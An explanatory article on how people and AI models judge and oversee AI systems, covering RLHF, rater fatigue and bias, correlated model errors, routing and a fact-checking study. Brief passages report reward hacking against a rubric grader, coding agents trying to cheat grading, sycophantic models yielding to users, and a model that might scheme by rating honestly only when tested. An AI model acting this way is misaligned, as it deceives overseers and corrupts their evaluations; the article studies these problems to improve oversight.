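# How Fallible People and Fallible AI Models Can Oversee and Improve AI Systems Together

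## Where people and models judge AI systems, and how each goes wrong

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't make it helpful, honest or safe. Developers train those qualities in afterwards, and to do so they need judges to decide which of two answers is better, whether a claim is false, or whether a version of the model is fit for release. The judges used to be mostly people, but many are now other AI models, which are cheaper, faster and often more accurate. Both people and models make mistakes, so the practical question is when the two together are more reliable than the better one alone.

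People and models judge an AI system at many points. Before training, someone writes the standard for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a public example. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on its vision for its model, Claude, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Then people or models label training data, for example by marking whether a sentence is true or a request is dangerous, and compare pairs of outputs. Testers run the trained model on tasks and grade the results. Engineers and researchers review the code and the experiments behind it. Finally, a manager or committee decides whether to release the system.

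Four jobs recur wherever people and models judge AI systems. *Setting the standard* means defining what counts as good. *Producing* means making what is judged, such as an answer, a program or an experiment. *Checking* means comparing it with the standard, and *deciding* means acting on the result. One person or model can do several of these jobs at once, and it's easy to lose track of which. For example, a rater (a person who judges an AI system's output) who compares two answers without written instructions is both checking them and setting the standard, because nothing else defines "better". When software accepts whichever answer most raters chose, a voting rule determines the decision.

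### From one choice to a changed model

The best-known way to turn judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. In an example from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a user asks why people call Lucifer the morning star. One answer explains that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, and that its association with the Devil may have carried over to Lucifer. The other says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater picks the first answer, and the question, chosen answer and rejected answer become one row in the data set.

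From many thousands of such rows, developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the reward model first gives the Venus answer a score of 0.2 and the planet answer 0.5. The formula then predicts a 43% chance that the rater picks Venus. The rater did pick it, so training adjusts the reward model's weights to raise the Venus score and lower the planet score. If the scores became 1.1 and −0.3, the formula would predict an 80% chance. The reward model is useful because the same weights also score answers that no rater has seen. The chatbot now answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes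 the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After many rounds, the chatbot explains Venus more often and invents planets less often, or the reverse if enough raters chose badly.

Developers can also use a model as the rater. An AI rater may pick the better of two answers, as a person would, or score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Developers can then use that score directly as the reward. Researchers test raters, both human and AI, by comparing their verdicts with gold labels, the answers the researchers treat as correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, took its gold labels from high-quality human raters. A gold label is therefore often a more careful human judgement, and when it is wrong, a rater who judged the item correctly is marked wrong.

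Bad labels do damage that developers can easily miss. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a growing share of the training rows and trained reward models on the result. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the rows, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Yet with a tenth of the rows swapped, accuracy on the usual test fell by less than one percentage point. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information, and picking the answer the reward model scored highest out of 64 was no better than picking at random, even though the top score still rose with every increase in the number of candidates. Both reward models were small by current standards, and the larger one held up better.

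### How people err

People often lack the knowledge to judge an AI's answer. Someone who asks a chatbot with web search a question presumably doesn't know the answer, and so is a weak judge of the reply. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. In a sample of about 800 conversations, replies won more votes when their citations supported the claims beside them (a coefficient of 0.285 in the voting model), but the association was nearly as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are only correlations, and the weakness isn't universal, since voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about the scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant to the claim.

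Fatigue is easier to see over time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled some 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, by sentiment. Agreement among the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also began to give longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop paying attention. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but speed had no link with agreement. Timing was linked to agreement, which reached 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute. The students were supposed to work independently, but such high agreement raises the possibility that they sometimes conferred. If they did, part of the later fall in agreement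 wasn't due to fatigue.

Raters can also be inattentive when they aren't rushing. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then explain each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, who had picked the Venus explanation of the morning star, then praised the rejected planet answer for its "specific and accurate information". The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which might have reminded people of their choice, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the original choices were good. But it does suggest that a rater's written reasons are poor evidence of a considered judgement.

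Human judges also disagree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a data set in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had compared the same pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. Even where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A gold label therefore depends partly on who is hired to provide it. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste or values. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers express no preference at all, because people who are asked for an opinion will give one even if they don't have one. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

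People also favor AI systems that are pleasant to talk to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a model with and without instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model ended up with the right one on 81.9% of questions with those instructions and 59.6% without them. Yet people who discussed policy topics with one of the two versions rated the accurate one lower, at 3.76 against 4.41 out of five for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. The accuracy figures come from quiz questions and the ratings from chats about opinions, so the study doesn't show that people prefer false answers to true ones, and the accurate version may simply have come across as cold. But a more direct test points the same way. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500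 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

It is less clear how much of this gets into training. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), raters' preference for answers that validate the user varies between data sets and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But the risk is real, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

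### How models err

An AI rater doesn't get tired, but its wrong verdicts look like its correct ones. Jha had three fairly small open models judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The models changed their preferred answer on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. When that happens, one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the answers were too close to call, and a developer who runs the comparison only once can't tell whether they got the wrong one. A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the rater is right.

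Asking a second model to check the first helps less than one would hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models as graders with a cheaper type of grading model, and the language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper grader's confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap on a much larger scale, with 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. A judge that would have made a mistake itself will mark that mistake as correct. The AI judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves, and overrated models related to them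 the most.

AI judges are most biased when they judge their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer barely reduced this bias.

With reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is for, the rater's errors grow as training goes on. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small chatbot on medical rubrics, with the weak model GPT-4o-mini as the AI rater. Every 25 training steps, three much stronger models checked the criteria on which the chatbot had just begun to earn credit. They unanimously rejected 39% of the new credit early on and 65% by the end. In a typical case, the criterion asked for two things, the answer contained one, and the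 AI rater gave the point anyway. The true share of undeserved credit is probably higher, because the checkers were also AI models and only unanimous rejections counted.

A stronger AI rater lowered the figure to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But judges without the rubrics still preferred the chatbot from before training. The rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, and after training the answers were less concise and less correct. Better checking against the rubrics would not have fixed this, because the rubrics themselves were flawed.

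Checks can also work, as they did in a test of AI agents on very long programming jobs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained some attempt to cheat the grading, and that several layers of defence stopped all 132 cheats that made it into the finished work. That count includes only cheats the auditors identified, so it would exclude any that both the defences and the auditors missed.

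### Why keep people in the process

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used the name "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising an AI system when checking its work properly takes too much effort to do every time. Several proposals in 2018 used AI to help with the checking. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei suggested having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei suggested splitting a hard question into pieces that a person could handle with a model's help, then training the next model on the result. Jan Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI assistants to help people evaluate more capable systems. Researchers at Google DeepMind now use the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also just mean covering a large number of items.

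All of these schemes keep a role for people, which needs defending once AI raters are more accurate than the human ones, as the one in the Google DeepMind study was. One reason Jain and colleagues give is that what people want is a fact about people, and it changes. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a rater's judgement may extend the developer's own, serve as evidence about some matter of fact, or carry authority. A more accurate model can supply better evidence, but accuracy doesn't give it authority, just as a good opinion poll can't replace an election. A good enough model might predict what people would say after careful thought better than a hurried rater can say it, but someone would have to keep testing those predictions against actual people. This justifies some human input, though maybe far less than a rating for every answer.

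A second judge adds most when it makes different errors from the first, and there is some evidence that people make different errors from AI judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tracked the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Using several AI judges or reversing the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

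The last argument is about trust. Jain and colleagues point out that a capable model might scheme and sabotage the rating process. People can do that too, but institutions have had much more practice guarding against untrustworthy people. A good test score doesn't prove that a model can be trusted, because a scheming model could rate honestly whenever it was likely being tested.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human overseers miss errors and can add inaccuracies and biases of their own. Worse, a badly designed process can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether a person is present. By that measure, a reviewer who approves whatever the AI rater recommends adds nothing,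 and one who overrules it at random makes the result worse.

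## How two imperfect judges can beat the better one

Combining a person with a model can only help on items where one is right and the other is wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, it doesn't matter whose verdict the developer takes. So a developer needs to know how often the two judges fail on the same items, as well as how accurate each one is.

### Four outcomes and a ceiling

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers with gold labels, and that both a group of people and a model have judged every one. In this constructed example, the verdicts line up as follows:

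| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 660 | 90 | 750 |
| People wrong | 140 | 110 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In the example, the model is right 80% of the time and people 75%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the *opportunity* as the share of items on which people are right and the model is wrong, here 9%. Taking the people's verdict on those items would correct the model's errors. The *risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right, here 14%. Taking the people's verdict on those items would replace right answers with wrong ones.

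A perfect chooser would always pick the right verdict when either judge gave it, so it would be right on 660 + 140 + 90 = 890 answers, or 89%. Nobody can build one, since it would need the correct answers in advance, but 89% is the upper limit for any method that picks one of the two verdicts.

That 89% is the model's 80% plus the opportunity of 9%, and it is also the people's 75% plus the risk of 14%. So the perfect chooser beats the model by the opportunity and beats people by the risk, and its gain over the better judge is the smaller of the two, which is nine points in this example. A very accurate model therefore leaves little to gain. If the model were right 98% of the time, the opportunity couldn't exceed 2%, however good the people were.

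The accuracies alone don't fix the ceiling. If the errors of people and model were independent, both would be wrong on 20% × 25% = 5% of the answers, and the ceiling would be 95%. If people also missed everything the model missed, the ceiling would be 80%, and asking them would be pointless. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap:

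share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero when they are independent. In the example, 0.11 = 0.05 + ρ × 0.4 × 0.433, so ρ is about 0.35. With these error rates, ρ can't exceed 0.87, because people make some errors that the model can't share.

All of this depends on the gold labels being correct. If a label is wrong and the model makes the same mistake but people don't, the table lists a real opportunity as a risk.

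### Sending some answers to people

In practice, the developer has to guess which verdict to take. Suppose the developer sends 200 answers to people and keeps the model's verdict on the other 800. The model is wrong on 120 of the 200, whereas a random selection would include about 40 model errors. The model is right on the remaining 80 and on 720 of the 800.

If people get 110 of their 200 right, the total is 720 + 110 = 830, and the combination beats both judges. If they get only 75 right, the total is 795, which is worse than using the model alone. The break-even point is 80, the number the model would have got right on the same answers. So people only need to beat the model on these 200 answers, not overall. Getting 110 right is 55%, far below their usual 75%, but it still helps because the model gets only 40% of those answers right.

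In the table, people are right on 45% of the model's errors and 82.5% of the answers it judges correctly. If the 200 answers were typical, the developer should expect people to get about 54 + 66 = 120 right. But answers that are hard for a model to judge are often hard for people too, in which case people could easily get fewer right.

Choosing the 200 answers at random would be a mistake, because people would get about 150 of them right and the model 640 of the rest. That total of 790 is ten fewer than the model would get right alone. A random sample is still a good way to measure the model's accuracy.

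### Why more votes add so little

With three or more judges, the developer can take a majority vote. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, all three are right on 42.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 42.2%, so the majority is right 84.4% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that on yes-or-no questions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is better than chance and they err independently.

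The problem is the second condition. Two examples show why, each with three raters who answer yes-or-no questions with 75% accuracy, as before. In the first, all three know the answers to the same half of the questions and flip a coin on the rest. The majority is right on only half of the coin-flip questions, so the vote is still 75% accurate and the extra raters add nothing. In the second, all three get the same one in ten questions wrong and make independent errors on the others. Their vote is 83.3% accurate, but adding more raters can't raise it above 90%.

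The correlation between any two raters' errors is exactly one third in both groups, so a developer can't use it to predict how much a vote will help. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations also don't determine how many questions every model gets wrong. No vote or router that outputs one of the models' own answers can be right on those questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model predicted 2.3% from the pairwise correlations. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

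For AI raters voting on judgements, the most direct evidence comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and Kohli converted it into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

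effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more similar judges would never raise it above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other data sets the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated, and cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

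When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the gold label is only a majority opinion. But ambiguity isn't the main explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed.

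A larger panel also did worse than its best member on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of exam-style questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often settled on it. Voting does have the advantage of needing no gold labels, without which a developer can't be sure which model is best.

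### Combining confidence as well as verdicts

Bayesian combination weights each verdict by the strength of the evidence behind it, whereas a majority vote counts confident and hesitant verdicts equally. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks at it. A person calls it true with 60% confidence, and a model calls it true with 80%. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, the developer can multiply their odds. The person's odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the model's are 80/20, or 4, so the combined odds are 6, which is an 86% probability that the claim is true. If the model instead calls the claim false with 80% confidence, the combined odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, which is a 27% probability that the claim is true, so the combined verdict agrees with the model's.

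This multiplication overcounts the evidence when the judges share errors. If the person and the model relied on the same misleading web page, the probability that their shared answer is right is much lower than 86%. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for combining judgments that estimates from data how much the judges' errors overlap. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition models sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category.

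Their statistical model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for each category, which tends to be higher for the right category. It also allows the two judges' scores to be correlated. The researchers fitted the model on photographs with known labels, then used both judges' verdicts and confidence levels to calculate the most probable category for each remaining photograph.

The hidden scores of a person and a machine had a correlation of around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. According to the paper's theory, combining two equally good judges multiplies the strength of the signal by √(2 / (1 + correlation)). Adding an equally good machine to a person therefore strengthens the signal by about 20%, while adding a second person strengthens it by about 8%. Even a machine whose signal is only 80% as strong as the person's would add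 slightly more than a second person.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a person paired with a machine could beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Mixed pairs did so only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Adding AlexNet, the weakest machine, sometimes helped a person less than adding a second person did. The machines were image classifiers working on noisy pictures, so the exact correlations may not carry over to people and language models judging long answers.

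The study's results are a good reason to ask people how sure they are. On the most distorted pictures, a combination that used only the two verdicts was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the person's three-level confidence rating raised this to 68.6%. Also using the machine's probabilities and correcting for the categories each judge tended to confuse raised it to 74.8%.

Bayesian combination can in principle beat the perfect chooser, because it can pick an answer that neither judge ranked first. Suppose one classifier gives bear 50% and dog 45%, and another gives cat 50% and dog 45%. Dog is then the best combined answer. Combination can't beat the perfect chooser on yes-or-no questions, where one of two disagreeing judges must be right.

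### Learning when to defer

Collecting a human verdict on every item is expensive. An older approach, rejection learning, trains a model to hand off only the items on which its confidence is too low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) pointed out that this ignores how accurate the recipient is. In its example, a model is bad at detecting a kind of skin cancer that lacks the usual pigment, so it hands those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should have answered despite its low confidence. The paper proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model to make the whole system accurate, taking the person's mistakes into account.

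In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that if all errors are equally bad and asking the person adds no penalty, the best possible rule is for the model to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right about the item. For example, the model should keep an item if it has a 55% chance of being right and the person has a 50% chance, but defer if its chance is 90% and the person's is 95%.

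A straightforward way to apply the rule is to train the model as usual, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two models' confidence. But the first model then learns without any regard for the person, and may use its limited capacity on items the person already handles perfectly. Mozannar and Sontag instead gave the model an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers. During training, the model was always rewarded for the right answer, and it was also rewarded for deferring on items the person got right. In simulations with a very simple model, a version of this method that focused the model on the person's mistakes beat the comparison of confidences by 6.4 points on average.

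They also tested the method on small photographs with a simulated annotator, whose verdicts came from real crowdworkers' labels. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time and the combined system 96.3%, a modest gain but a real case of complementarity. In the combined system, the model judged about half of the pictures itself and was right on 99.2% of them. The more obvious method, comparing confidences, was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the annotator alone.

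A combination can be more accurate overall but worse in other ways. In another of their tests, a classifier and a simulated expert looked for hateful or offensive tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.23 between the two rates. The expert's gap was only 0.03, but when the system chose between the two by comparing their confidences, the gap grew to 0.45. A developer who cares about a particular kind of error therefore needs to count it separately.

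Learning to defer also needs many examples of the person's judgements, and usually assumes that the person doesn't change. Shi and colleagues point out that people's accuracy changes with practice and with the assistance they receive, so a rule learned from unassisted raters may fail once those raters see a model's advice.

### Good calibration isn't enough

Most routing methods rely on confidence scores, which can be good in two ways. They can be well calibrated, meaning they match how often the judge is right, or they can separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

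A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the developer can't use its confidence to choose which answers to send to people. A model that reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a cutoff between the two would catch all its errors.

Developers can often fix calibration by rescaling the scores, for example turning every 95% into 80%. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, it can't improve AUROC, so it won't help a developer find errors that the original scores failed to pick out. It is still useful for comparing a person with a model, because 80% should mean the same thing for both.

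Shi and colleagues measured both properties on tasks related to AI safety. The AUROC was 0.73 for the confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. For people, they used the level of agreement within a group of raters, and its AUROC was 0.64. Rescaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all the tasks, but the gap within individual data sets stayed at 14 to 18 percentage points. The pooled gap can be small even when the scores are misleading on each kind of task, because overconfidence on one can cancel out underconfidence on another.

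In the example of 1,000 answers, the selection sent people 60% of the model's errors and 10% of its right answers. Treated as a yes-or-no flag, that selection has an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than Sonnet's stated confidence. Even so, the outcome ranged from a gain of 30 right answers to a loss of five, depending on how well people judged the answers they received.

Other measurements suggest that the weak signal is a common problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was spread similarly over its right and wrong answers. A simple confidence threshold worked in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, however. Chen had similar trouble choosing among models. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, a perfect chooser among 15 models would have beaten the best one by 4.4 points, but the best trained router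 gained only about half a point, which could easily be chance. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question and a description of every model's strengths, it always picked the model that was strongest overall.

### A second model in place of people

Models share more errors with each other than with people, so replacing the people in the table with a second model would save money but leave less room for improvement. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect chooser could reach between 78.1% and 79.1% with people and one of the models, but only 74.9% with the two models.

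In the example of 1,000 answers, pairing the first model with a second model can give a lower ceiling than pairing it with people, even if the second model is more accurate than people. Suppose the second model is right 80% of the time, like the first, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Both are then wrong on 4% + 0.6 × 16% = 13.6% of answers, so the ceiling is 86.4%. With people, who were right only 75% of the time, the ceiling was 89%.

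Picking models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Chen's tests on the easier benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a company's models and 0.46 across companies. On a harder benchmark, the difference almost vanished (0.40 against 0.38). The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case, in which a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

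Choosing a model from a different family may not reduce shared errors much, even when it lowers the correlation between errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because part of the overlap in the formula for shared errors comes from the error rates alone, and a model that is more different but less accurate can make that part bigger.

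Confidence may not expose the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 hard science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

A developer can detect some shared errors without any gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and a developer using this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check can't detect an error when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels that looks the same as a correct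 answer.

People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people would provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate relies on labels drawn at random from the pool of 100 annotators, so it ignores any habits that particular raters share. An actual team with the same training and instructions could provide fewer independent votes.

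People are not always the better second judge. If the second model in the example were right 86% of the time, with the same correlation of 0.6, the pair's ceiling would be about 89%, the same as with people. Even alone, that model would beat the 83% from the successful routing example. A developer who can get a much better model should probably do that before building an elaborate system for combining judges. But the new model would still share some errors with the old one, and comparing their verdicts would never reveal them.

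## Checking facts in Gemini's answers

Fact-checking has given the clearest success so far. In the Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that was much more accurate than the people they recruited, yet giving some of its work to those people still improved accuracy. The improvement was only a few percentage points, but the sentences being checked came from a real product, whereas much of the earlier research on complementarity used tidier problems such as sorting photographs or predicting people's incomes.

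Raters had to decide whether a single sentence in a chatbot's answer was accurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the project had results, Bridgers (2024) explained that people already find this task difficult, and that it has a more objective right answer than judgements of preference or quality. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from real conversations with Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the app Bard. In an example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini explains that phosphorus and nitrogen cause algae blooms, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

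### The AI rater and its confidence

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks people had written out step by step, and it followed the same five steps. Given a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it first split the sentence into separate claims, such as that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a large part of a person's daily needs. It then searched the web for evidence for and against each claim. Next it picked out the most useful quotes, such as one putting an adult's needs at 40 milligrams a day and another listing 58.8 milligrams in 100 grams of strawberries. After that it explained whether the quotes supported each claim. Finally it judged the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim was. An ordinary computer program checked that each quote appeared word for word in the search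 results, so the AI rater couldn't make quotes up, though it could pick misleading ones.

The AI rater did all of this 50 times for every sentence. On average, about 33 attempts passed the program's checks, and the researchers used the majority verdict among those. The AI rater's confidence was the share of passing attempts that agreed with the majority. If 20 out of 33 attempts called a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Confidence couldn't fall below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts. Fifty attempts take far more computing than asking a model how sure it is, but the score doesn't depend on the model's own description of its confidence.

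The researchers recruited the human raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They selected raters for general competence rather than fact-checking skill. The raters took a short tutorial and passed a quiz before they began. In the first round, 475 people checked the sentences with their own web searches and no help from the AI rater. Each sentence received about 5.5 usable ratings.

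### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI rater matched the gold label on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for a single person and 80.6% for the majority vote of all the people who rated each sentence. Based on these figures alone, human raters seem unnecessary.

The picture changes where the AI rater was unsure. The researchers gave people every sentence on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower, and kept the AI rater's verdict on the rest. The result was 89.3% accuracy, better than either could manage alone. The total is easy to rebuild from the reported percentages, which give these approximate counts:

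| AI rater's confidence | Sentences | AI rater right | People's majority right | Verdict used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) | AI rater's |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | People's |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) | 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 (89.3%) |

People were also less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the others, but only by 11 points, compared with 32 points for the AI rater. Routing depends on this kind of difference. The confidence score was also fairly good at finding errors, since the 280 sentences made up 15% of the set but contained 111 of the AI rater's 236 mistakes (47%). It was reasonably well calibrated at the low end, where the AI rater's accuracy was 60.5% for scores between 0.50 and 0.62.

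The gain was small, at 31 sentences out of 1,918, but statistically significant. It didn't depend on an exact cutoff, because a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI rater. People had to rate only one sentence in seven to achieve it.

But no person would have checked the other 125 mistakes, because the AI rater was confident about those sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Shi and colleagues also warn that confidence-based routing in general can keep people from reviewing a model's most confident mistakes.

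### What to show the raters

The AI rater was less accurate than people on these sentences, so the obvious next step, giving people its work to help them, could easily make them less accurate.

In the second round, the researchers compared ten separate groups of raters on the less certain sentences. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI rater's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotes the AI rater had selected, which the researchers called evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a debate made up of two full reports, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it wasn't.

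On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%). Search results with selected quotes raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Accuracy with each of the six displays that included reasoning, verdicts or confidence was slightly higher than without help, but the differences could be due to chance. Accuracy was lowest with debate, at 64.9%, although the researchers point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides and that debate gave raters about twice as much text to read as the next longest display.

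The averages hide a large difference between the displays, which appears when the sentences are split by whether the AI rater was right. The two middle columns below are rough estimates from the paper's overall accuracies and regression coefficients:

| What the rater saw | AI rater right (169 sentences) | AI rater wrong (111 sentences) | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI rater | 71% | 61% | 67.3% |
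| Search results and quotes | 80% | slightly above 61% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 88% | 42% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right. When it was wrong, they probably did worse than chance, even though most of them would have judged the sentence correctly without help. This over-reliance cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Raters who saw only the search results and quotes improved less when the AI rater was right, but their accuracy didn't measurably drop when it was wrong.

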